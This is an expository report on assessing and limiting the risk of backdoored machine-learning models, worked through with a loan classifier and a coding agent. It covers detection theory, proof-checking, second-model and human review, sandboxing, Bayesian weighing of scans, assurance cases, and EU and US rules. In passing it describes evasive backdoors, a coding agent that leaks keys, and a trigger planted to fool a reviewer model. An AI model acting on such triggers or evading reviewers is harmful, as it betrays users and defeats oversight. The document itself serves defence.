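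With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is about

1 − (a constant) · d · ε,

where d is the VC dimension of the class, the measure of richness that also determines how much data learning takes. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d. To do so, it has the suspect function label random inputs, learns a new function from a sample of those labels, and checks whether the new function agrees with the suspect on the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a vote. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the new function resembles the honest one.

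If d is 100 and ε is one in a billion, the proof allows samples of 200 million inputs, and the defender is wrong less than twice in a million games. Because the labels come from the suspect classifier, the bank wouldn't have to wait for any loans to be repaid. However, the general learning method behind this result takes exponential time, so the defence is practical only for classes that somebody knows how to learn efficiently.

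Defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at a leaf, where the questions end. If all inputs are equally common, one input in 2^k reaches a given leaf after k questions. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the attacker alters at most one input in a billion. The trigger must take at least 15 questions in either the honest or the altered tree. At most 3 per cent of random inputs take 15 or more questions in the honest tree, so a defender who flags every input that does so will be wrong at most about 3 per cent of the time. This defence needs no examples and runs the tree only once.

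Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on general computer programs, so no efficient defence works on every program. Their attacker hides the altered answer with obfuscation, which Choudhary and colleagues consider impractical. The result therefore doesn't show that defence is hopeless for networks that developers train in the usual way.

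An attacker who can only poison training data is weaker. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who convey the secret rule for triggers only through the labels on training examples. If the model learns that rule in training, a defender can learn it too by running the same training procedure, with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a simple secret rule produced a working backdoor that the defender could reconstruct. A rule based on a hard cryptographic problem produced neither a working backdoor nor a successful reconstruction.

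This would help the software company only after an incident, because the labelled examples have to include triggers. By then the company may have logs of inputs that set off the backdoor and could train a filter to block similar ones. This approach doesn't limit Snoogle, which can also tamper with the random numbers and the weights.

### Making the model prove each answer

Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. A user who checks every answer doesn't need to know whether the model is honest. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, turn this into a design for language models. A Self-Proving model gives an answer y to a question x and then has to convince a verifier, a short program that people have written for that kind of question. The verifier may ask several follow-up questions before it accepts or rejects. It must be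 sound, which means that for every x and every wrong y,

Pr(the verifier accepts y) ≤ s,

where s is some small number. This must hold for every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how this works. Suppose the model answers that the largest number dividing both 84 and 30 is 6. As proof it supplies the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

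84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, no pair of whole numbers would have worked, because every such sum is a multiple of 6.

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.7 million weights on this problem, for numbers up to 10,000. With ordinary training, it was right 99.8 per cent of the time but could not prove its answers. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it was right 98.8 per cent of the time but proved only 60.3 per cent of its answers. When the examples also showed intermediate steps of the calculation, it was right 98.6 per cent of the time and proved 96.7 per cent. About 2 per cent of its answers were therefore correct but came without a valid proof, and the user has to reject them.

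These percentages are averages over ordinary inputs, and a backdoor could reduce them to zero on inputs that contain its trigger. The verifier is sound on every input, so an attacker could make the model fail to answer but couldn't get a wrong answer accepted.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of output that can be relied on without trusting the model that produced it. Several groups have trained language models to write proofs for checkers such as Lean, which confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the model that wrote it was backdoored. The reader still has to trust the checker and read the statement of the theorem. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that the formal theorem may not match the informal claim it is supposed to express, and a checker can't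 detect the mismatch.

A check can also rely on chance. To confirm that a large table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B, a user can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such checks. The supplier can't prepare for the test because it doesn't know r in advance.

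### Answers without a quick check

A verifier needs a definition of a correct answer that it can test now. Whether a loan was a good decision depends on what the borrower does over the next few years, so it cannot be proved from the application form. The bank can check narrower claims, such as whether an approved applicant's income is above the minimum and the repayments are below a third of that income. A short program can enforce these rules on every approval. Snoogle could then sell approvals only to people who meet the rules, but some of those people would still be bad risks.

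Tests can't rule out malicious code, although code looks more promising because the company can run it. Tests cover a limited number of inputs, so a model can write malicious code that passes the company's tests, just as Snoogle's model passed the bank's. For example, a login function may handle every ordinary password correctly and also accept one secret password that no test contains.

A formal proof that the code meets its specification covers every input, but only for properties that someone has written down. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even then, it may not forbid the program from sending a copy of the list to a third party.

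*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) considers programming tasks that are impractical to specify formally. It replaces the hand-written verifier with a weaker but trusted language model, which learns from labelled examples how to question the model that wrote the code. This extends the idea to the software company's everyday work, but loses its strongest guarantee. The trained verifier may do well on average and still accept some malicious code. The paper therefore distinguishes average error from worst-case error, which matters here because a backdoor in the coding model would be designed to produce the worst case.

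### A second model

If the bank can't prove that a decision is right, it can approve a loan only when both Snoogle's classifier and one from an unrelated supplier approve it. Snoogle's key has no effect on the other classifier. If that classifier wrongly approves one bad applicant in twenty, a bad applicant who bought Snoogle's approval will get the loan only about one time in twenty. The bank will lose some business, though, because it will refuse more good applicants. If each classifier wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, the two together may refuse up to 10 per cent.

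The calculation assumes that the classifiers fail separately. The chance that both are wrong is

P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong).

If two classifiers each get 5 per cent of applications wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25 per cent. If the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong on 2.5 per cent, ten times as many. Two classifiers trained on the same past loans will probably share some mistakes, and if borrowers have planted a false pattern in those loans, both may learn it. The bank can count shared mistakes on its test applications, but that won't reveal a trigger they both learned.

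A readable scoring table is a good check on Snoogle's classifier. The bank can write the table itself, and no one can hide a rule in it. When the table and the classifier give different results, a loan officer can decide.

Independent coding models are harder to find. Two models with different names may be built from the same base model, and a backdoor in the base could survive in both. Developers also train models on other models' outputs and on much of the same public code. The software company should therefore check what both models were built from and trained on before treating them as independent.

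Comparing their work also takes more effort, because two correct programs can look very different. The company could run both on the same inputs and investigate any difference, but this would miss a secret password, as ordinary tests do. A second model is more useful as a reviewer that reads the code. Zhang and colleagues warn that although models acting as judges agree well with people on average, they may favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A model that writes malicious code could exploit these biases. If both models had the same backdoor, the one writing the code could put the reviewer's trigger in a comment.

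Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. The company should therefore measure its own pair's performance, for instance by adding known security holes to some programs and counting how many the reviewer finds.

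### Human review

A human reviewer doesn't share a model's weights, but has limited time and makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe a review as a series of small checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Their example is a conference schedule that a model has labelled free of conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and breaks at least one, an organiser who checks one at random has at least a 1/J chance of finding a conflict. This holds however persuasive the model's account of the schedule is, because the organiser checks against fixed records instead.

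Random checks work well when faults are common but badly when there is only one, such as a single poisoned document in a long training run. More checks also create more false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly failed a sound function 2 per cent of the time and rejected a program after any failure, they would reject a sound program about a third of the time after twenty checks. Smaller checks are easier to get right, but each one takes some of the reviewer's attention.

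Asking the model to explain its work can make the review worse. In a study by Si and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, a language model's explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. In other experiments, where a single adviser argued for an answer, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The company's reviewers should therefore read the code before the model's description of it, starting with the parts that handle passwords, payments and outside connections.

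Loan officers at the bank should likewise decide before they see the classifier's output. They are unlikely to notice the trigger, but they may notice that the applicant is a poor risk. If one approval in a thousand is bought, a random sample of 200 approvals has an 18 per cent chance of including a bought one. The officers' time is better spent on large loans and on cases where the scoring table disagrees with the classifier than on random checks.

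### Limits on what an answer can set in motion

The bank can also reduce the loss from a bad decision. The thousand bought loans in its threat model could cost it up to ten million. If the classifier can approve only loans of up to 5,000 without an officer's agreement, the same customers could cost the bank up to 2.5 million, plus the losses on any bad loans the officers approve. A monthly ceiling on automatic approvals would limit the loss further. The bank can set these limits without knowing anything about the backdoor, and they also reduce losses from shortcuts and ordinary errors.

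For the software company, the most useful limits are on what the coding agent can access. In ProjectDiscovery's experiment, the backdoored model leaked the project's passwords and keys every time the trigger appeared. An agent on an isolated machine with no passwords or keys and no connection to outside servers could not have leaked them. On such a machine, the agent can still write code and run tests on invented data. A person or a separate program then decides which changes enter the real project.

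Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. An instruction in the prompt not to open certain files isn't enough, because a backdoored model may open them anyway. The agent also must not have permission to change the rules that confine it, or to edit the tests and review settings its code has to pass.

Isolating the model no longer protects anyone once the company ships the code the model wrote. If that code includes a login function that accepts a secret password, the password will work on every customer's machine, however tightly the company confined the model. The company can reduce the harm by giving each part of its product only the access that part needs, so that someone who gets in through the login page can't also read the payment records.

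## Weighing the evidence and deciding

A bank that has tested and scanned its classifier still has to decide whether to use it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how far each check should move the decision:

odds after = odds before × P(result | tampered) / P(result | clean).

The odds of tampering are the chance that someone tampered with the model divided by the chance that nobody did. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how often a tampered model would give this result divided by how often a clean one would. Snoogle's backdoor doesn't change the test score, so the ratio for a good score is practically 1, and the bank should be as suspicious after the test as before.

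### A scan in numbers

A scan can do better. Suppose that 1 per cent of models like this one contain a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 80 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, because measured detection rates vary too much between kinds of model for one figure to fit them all.

Out of 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 80 of them and passes 20. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models and passes 9,405. So 20 of the 9,425 models that pass have a backdoor, and a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Of the 575 flagged models, 80 (about 14 per cent) have a backdoor. A flag is far too weak as evidence to justify accusing a supplier, but it may be enough reason to reject a free model when a similar one is available.

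If the attacker has trained the backdoor to evade this scanner, the scanner flags tampered models only as often as clean ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the chance that the model is tampered with stays at 1 per cent whatever the result.

A user seldom knows which kind of attacker to expect. If half of all backdoors are evasive, the scanner misses about 10 of the 50 ordinary ones and 48 of the 50 evasive ones, and a model that passes the scan has about a 0.6 per cent chance of containing a backdoor.

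### Why a second scanner adds little

After that clean scan, more than four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from backdoors the scanner can't detect. A second scanner with the same weakness would catch most of the ten ordinary backdoors that the first one missed, but hardly any of the other kind. Even if the two scanners' errors are independent, a second clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 0.61 to 0.52 per cent, and a hundred more scanners of the same type could not bring it below 0.5 per cent.

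Checking the file's hash can reduce the risk more than scanning does, and it costs less. Suppose that, of the 100 backdoors in 10,000 downloaded models, strangers added 60 after the developer released the file. If the software company obtains the right hash and its copy matches, it can rule out those 60 in a few minutes, which lowers the chance of a backdoor to 0.4 per cent. If half of the remaining 40 are evasive, a clean scan as well lowers the chance to about 0.24 per cent. The two checks work well together because being able to evade the scanner doesn't help a backdoor pass the hash check.

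### The starting figure

All this depends on the 1 per cent figure, and nobody knows what it should be. The table shows how much changing it affects the result for the same scanner.

| Chance before the scan | After a clean scan, ordinary backdoors only | After a clean scan, half evasive | After a flag, ordinary backdoors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 14% |
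| 10% | 2.3% | 6.3% | 64% |

A bank can't estimate the chance that a model has a backdoor by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because no one has confirmed a weight backdoor in a deployed model. Even if there were confirmed cases, an average over all published models would mislead the bank, because attackers choose their targets. A supplier that could make money by selling loan approvals has more reason to plant a backdoor than a hobbyist sharing a model that names colours.

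The figure also changes in response to the checks. If every bank ran the same published scanner, careless attackers would get caught or give up, and more of the remaining attackers would use backdoors that evade it. A likelihood ratio measured on last year's backdoors would then overstate how strongly a clean scan this year suggests that a model is safe.

### How low is low enough

The bank can partly avoid the problem by asking how high the chance would have to be to change its decision. Let B be what it gains from an honest Snoogle classifier, compared with its next best option, and L its net loss if the classifier turns out to have a backdoor. On average, using the classifier pays if

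odds of tampering < B / L.

Suppose the bank's next best option is its own scoring table, and Snoogle's classifier would earn 200,000 more than the table over the life of the contract. The bought loans in the bank's threat model could cost up to ten million. For the classifier to be worth using, the odds of that loss must be below 1 to 50, or about 2 per cent.

If the scanner that by design misses half of all backdoors finds nothing, the bank could accept a starting suspicion of up to 3 per cent. If it instead limits automatic approvals to 5,000, L falls to about 2.5 million, and the bank could accept a suspicion of up to 7 per cent without any scan, provided the limit doesn't reduce the gain.

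The formula has to include other people's losses. If the software company ships a login function with a secret password, its customers suffer most of the damage, so it will set L far too low if it counts only its own costs. The formula also gives an average, which is a poor guide for a firm that one bad outcome would ruin.

The decision also depends on how easily the user can undo an error. The bank can stop further losses by switching off the classifier the day it learns of the backdoor. The software company can replace a leaked password, but it can't recall source code that someone has copied, and getting every customer to install a repaired version may take months. When errors are hard to undo, evidence that arrives after the decision helps little, so the user needs more evidence before deciding.

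### Writing the argument down

A single probability doesn't show which check supports which belief, so engineers who need to show this write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with the claim that the reader is supposed to accept, followed by the supporting claims, the evidence for each, and the doubts that the evidence leaves. Operators of railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write such cases about safety.

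Confidence in a top claim depends on how its supporting claims combine. If the top claim needs four supporting claims to be true, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81 per cent. A supporting claim that serves as a backup raises confidence instead. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone planted a trigger and a 10 per cent chance that the loan limit fails, the chance of both is only 0.5 per cent, provided the two are independent. They would not be independent if a supplier's employee could both plant the trigger and change the limit.

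People tend to write these documents to justify a decision they have already made. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The bank should therefore ask someone who gains nothing from the project to fill in the doubts. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated "AI Red Team" to attack models before deployment, or use a certification body.

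### A case for the bank

The bank's top claim might be that the classifier can approve loans of up to 5,000 without a loan officer, even though some applicants would pay for an approval.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| It judges ordinary applicants well enough | 10,000 recent applications that Snoogle never saw | The next recession |
| Nobody chose the weights to suit a trigger | The bank retrained the classifier itself, with a standard program and its own seed | A harmful rule in the part of the program Snoogle wrote |
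| The training data contain no planted pattern | Signed records from each lender; a specialist's review | A few well-made false borrowers |
| The file in use is the retrained one | A hash check each time the classifier starts | Staff who can change both the file and the stored hash |
| A failure would cost a bounded amount | The 5,000 limit, a monthly ceiling and the bank's scoring table | Officers who wave through larger loans |

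The evidence in the second row matters most, and the bank can fill that row only because loan classifiers take little compute to train. If Snoogle refused to hand over the data and offered a clean scan instead, the row would be nearly empty, and the bank would be relying on the last row alone. It might still go ahead with a lower limit, but it should be aware of that reliance.

### A case for the software company

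The top claim here might be that engineers can use the downloaded model as a coding agent and that the company can ship the resulting code after review.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the developer's own release | A valid signature from the developer's known key | Tampering before release, or a stolen key |
| It has no backdoor of a familiar kind | Clean results from two different types of scanner, and an audit | Triggers based on meaning; models larger than any the scanners' makers tested |
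| It writes working code for this company | Recent tasks, each repeated and reworded | Rare failures |
| It can't leak secrets | An isolated machine with no passwords and no outside connection | A mistake in the set-up |
| Harmful code won't reach customers | Human review, tests and a second model | A flaw subtle enough to pass all three |

The last row is the weak one, and the first two don't make up for it, because the company can't repeat the training and a date or the product itself could be the trigger. More scanning would hardly help. The company could do better by narrowing the top claim to exclude code for passwords, payments and updates. Engineers would write that code themselves and use the model for the rest.

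Using the same file for a smaller job requires a much shorter case. If an engineer uses it on an isolated machine to invent sample customer names for a test database, the signature and the isolation are enough. Any case applies only to the current use, and it should be reviewed after a new version of the model, a warning about its base model or a connection to live systems.

### What Europe's rules require

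Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the accuracy requirement covers only performance. Tampering falls under the cybersecurity requirement. According to a note on AI contracts by the law firm Lewis Silkin, systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, and the safeguards should address data and model poisoning where appropriate.

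The safeguards have to suit the risk, but the article doesn't prescribe any particular evidence, such as a scan or a replay of the training. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte finds shortcomings in these provisions and interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance. If the technical standards measure only average performance, Snoogle's backdoored classifier could meet them.

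Whether the phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers Snoogle depends on who counts as the provider. If Snoogle sells the classifier it trained under its own name, Snoogle is the provider, and the rule about third parties doesn't fit it. A bank that has a system developed and puts it into service under the bank's own name is the provider, and would have good reason to treat its contractor as one of the third parties it must guard against.

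None of this applies to the bank yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already in service by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs Snoogle's classifier in November 2027 could run it unchanged for years without having to meet Article 15.

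A coding model isn't high-risk merely because it writes code. Besides publishing the training summary, its developer has had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, though some open-source models are exempt from this. Neither duty requires evidence that nobody tampered with the weights.

### What American guidance and purchasing rules require

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, which NIST published in 2025, deals directly with tampering, including poisoning, backdoors and supply-chain attacks, and describes the limits of known defences. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which makes it a useful starting point for a threat model. But it is voluntary guidance with no pass mark, so a supplier can't truthfully claim that it certifies a model as clean.

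The main new purchasing rule concerns language models that American agencies buy through the General Services Administration (GSA). According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the March draft banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", but GSA dropped the ban in June. The final clause took effect on 19 October.

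Suppliers must still favour American systems as far as they can. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, they must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request. This is close to asking about tampering, but suppliers can disclose only what they know. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that they may show due diligence with subcontractors' attestations and existing audit or certification material, though a subcontractor that had planted a backdoor would presumably still sign an attestation.

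FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government also reserves the right to test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and to suspend its use at any time. Those tests could include a search for backdoors, though the clause as FedScoop describes it doesn't require one.

Suppliers don't have to pass the foreign-control terms on to developers of fully open models, meaning those whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public. This exemption doesn't cover models with only public weights. The distinction is reasonable because outsiders can study how a fully open model was trained and may be able to repeat the training. But the exemption requires only publication, so someone still has to check the model.

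A stricter rule applies to the Chinese company DeepSeek. In summer 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove its products. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) gives the reasons as data reaching China, intelligence collection, and exposure to malware and other security weaknesses. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, and contractors who find a covered product must report it within three business days. A software company that sells to these agencies or contractors therefore needs to know which models its own was built from, and a clean scan would not exempt it.

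CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that an agency can ask for an exception if it has a "compelling justification", such as a critical task it couldn't otherwise perform. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders without giving detailed reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

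| Rule | On performance | On tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, EU AI Act | Appropriate accuracy, with declared figures | Safeguards against poisoning where appropriate; no set evidence |
| NIST guidance | Not its main subject | Describes attacks and defences; voluntary |
| GSA clause | Reasonable efforts at accuracy; the government may run tests | Disclosure of known changes for foreign governments |
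| DeepSeek order | Nothing | Excludes the developer whatever the evidence |

### Whether to insist on proof of origin

Suppliers strongly opposed GSA's first draft. The draft used the idea of "American AI systems", which GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined as systems developed and produced in the United States. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, objected that nobody could tell what this meant, and that the rule would exclude broad classes of useful components even where all government data stayed in a controlled environment.

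PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed GSA's later move to judge foreign ownership by risk, but said the duties that the June draft would have passed on to open-weight developers were unworkable. A developer that gives a model away may have no contract with the people using it. FedScoop quotes Bruce Andrews of Nvidia making the general objection: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

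The suppliers have a good case when the possible loss is small. An unsigned model on an isolated machine, doing work that someone checks, can be useful even if the chance of a backdoor is several per cent. A model's nationality is also only a rough guide to whether someone has tampered with it. In Booz Allen's trials, the coding model with the fewest security flaws was Chinese, and a stranger can plant a backdoor in an American model for less than $100. But Andrews's principle covers only part of the danger, because a coding model can put a security hole in a product without seeing confidential data.

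The opposing view is that users should treat an unverified model as compromised wherever someone gains from misusing it. Bayes' rule supports this for the bank. If Snoogle can prepare for every check the bank might run on the finished file, the likelihood ratios are all close to 1, so the checks barely change the bank's initial suspicion. That suspicion shouldn't be tiny when the supplier could profit from selling approvals.

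An organization can still use a model it treats as compromised, if it assumes that the trigger exists and works out what an attacker could do with it. Tan and colleagues take this approach even to models that pass their gate, restricting the models' permissions, network connections and access to files because prevention is difficult. They also plan to measure how often staff ask for exceptions, which matters because engineers who can't get a model through the gate may download it somewhere else.

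The cautious view is better when someone has a motive to tamper with the model and the user can't limit or undo the damage, as with login code that is about to reach customers. Even then, proof of origin isn't enough, because a genuine signature doesn't rule out tampering by the developer. A purchasing rule based on what a compromised model could do would admit many models that a rule based on origin excludes, and reject some that it allows.
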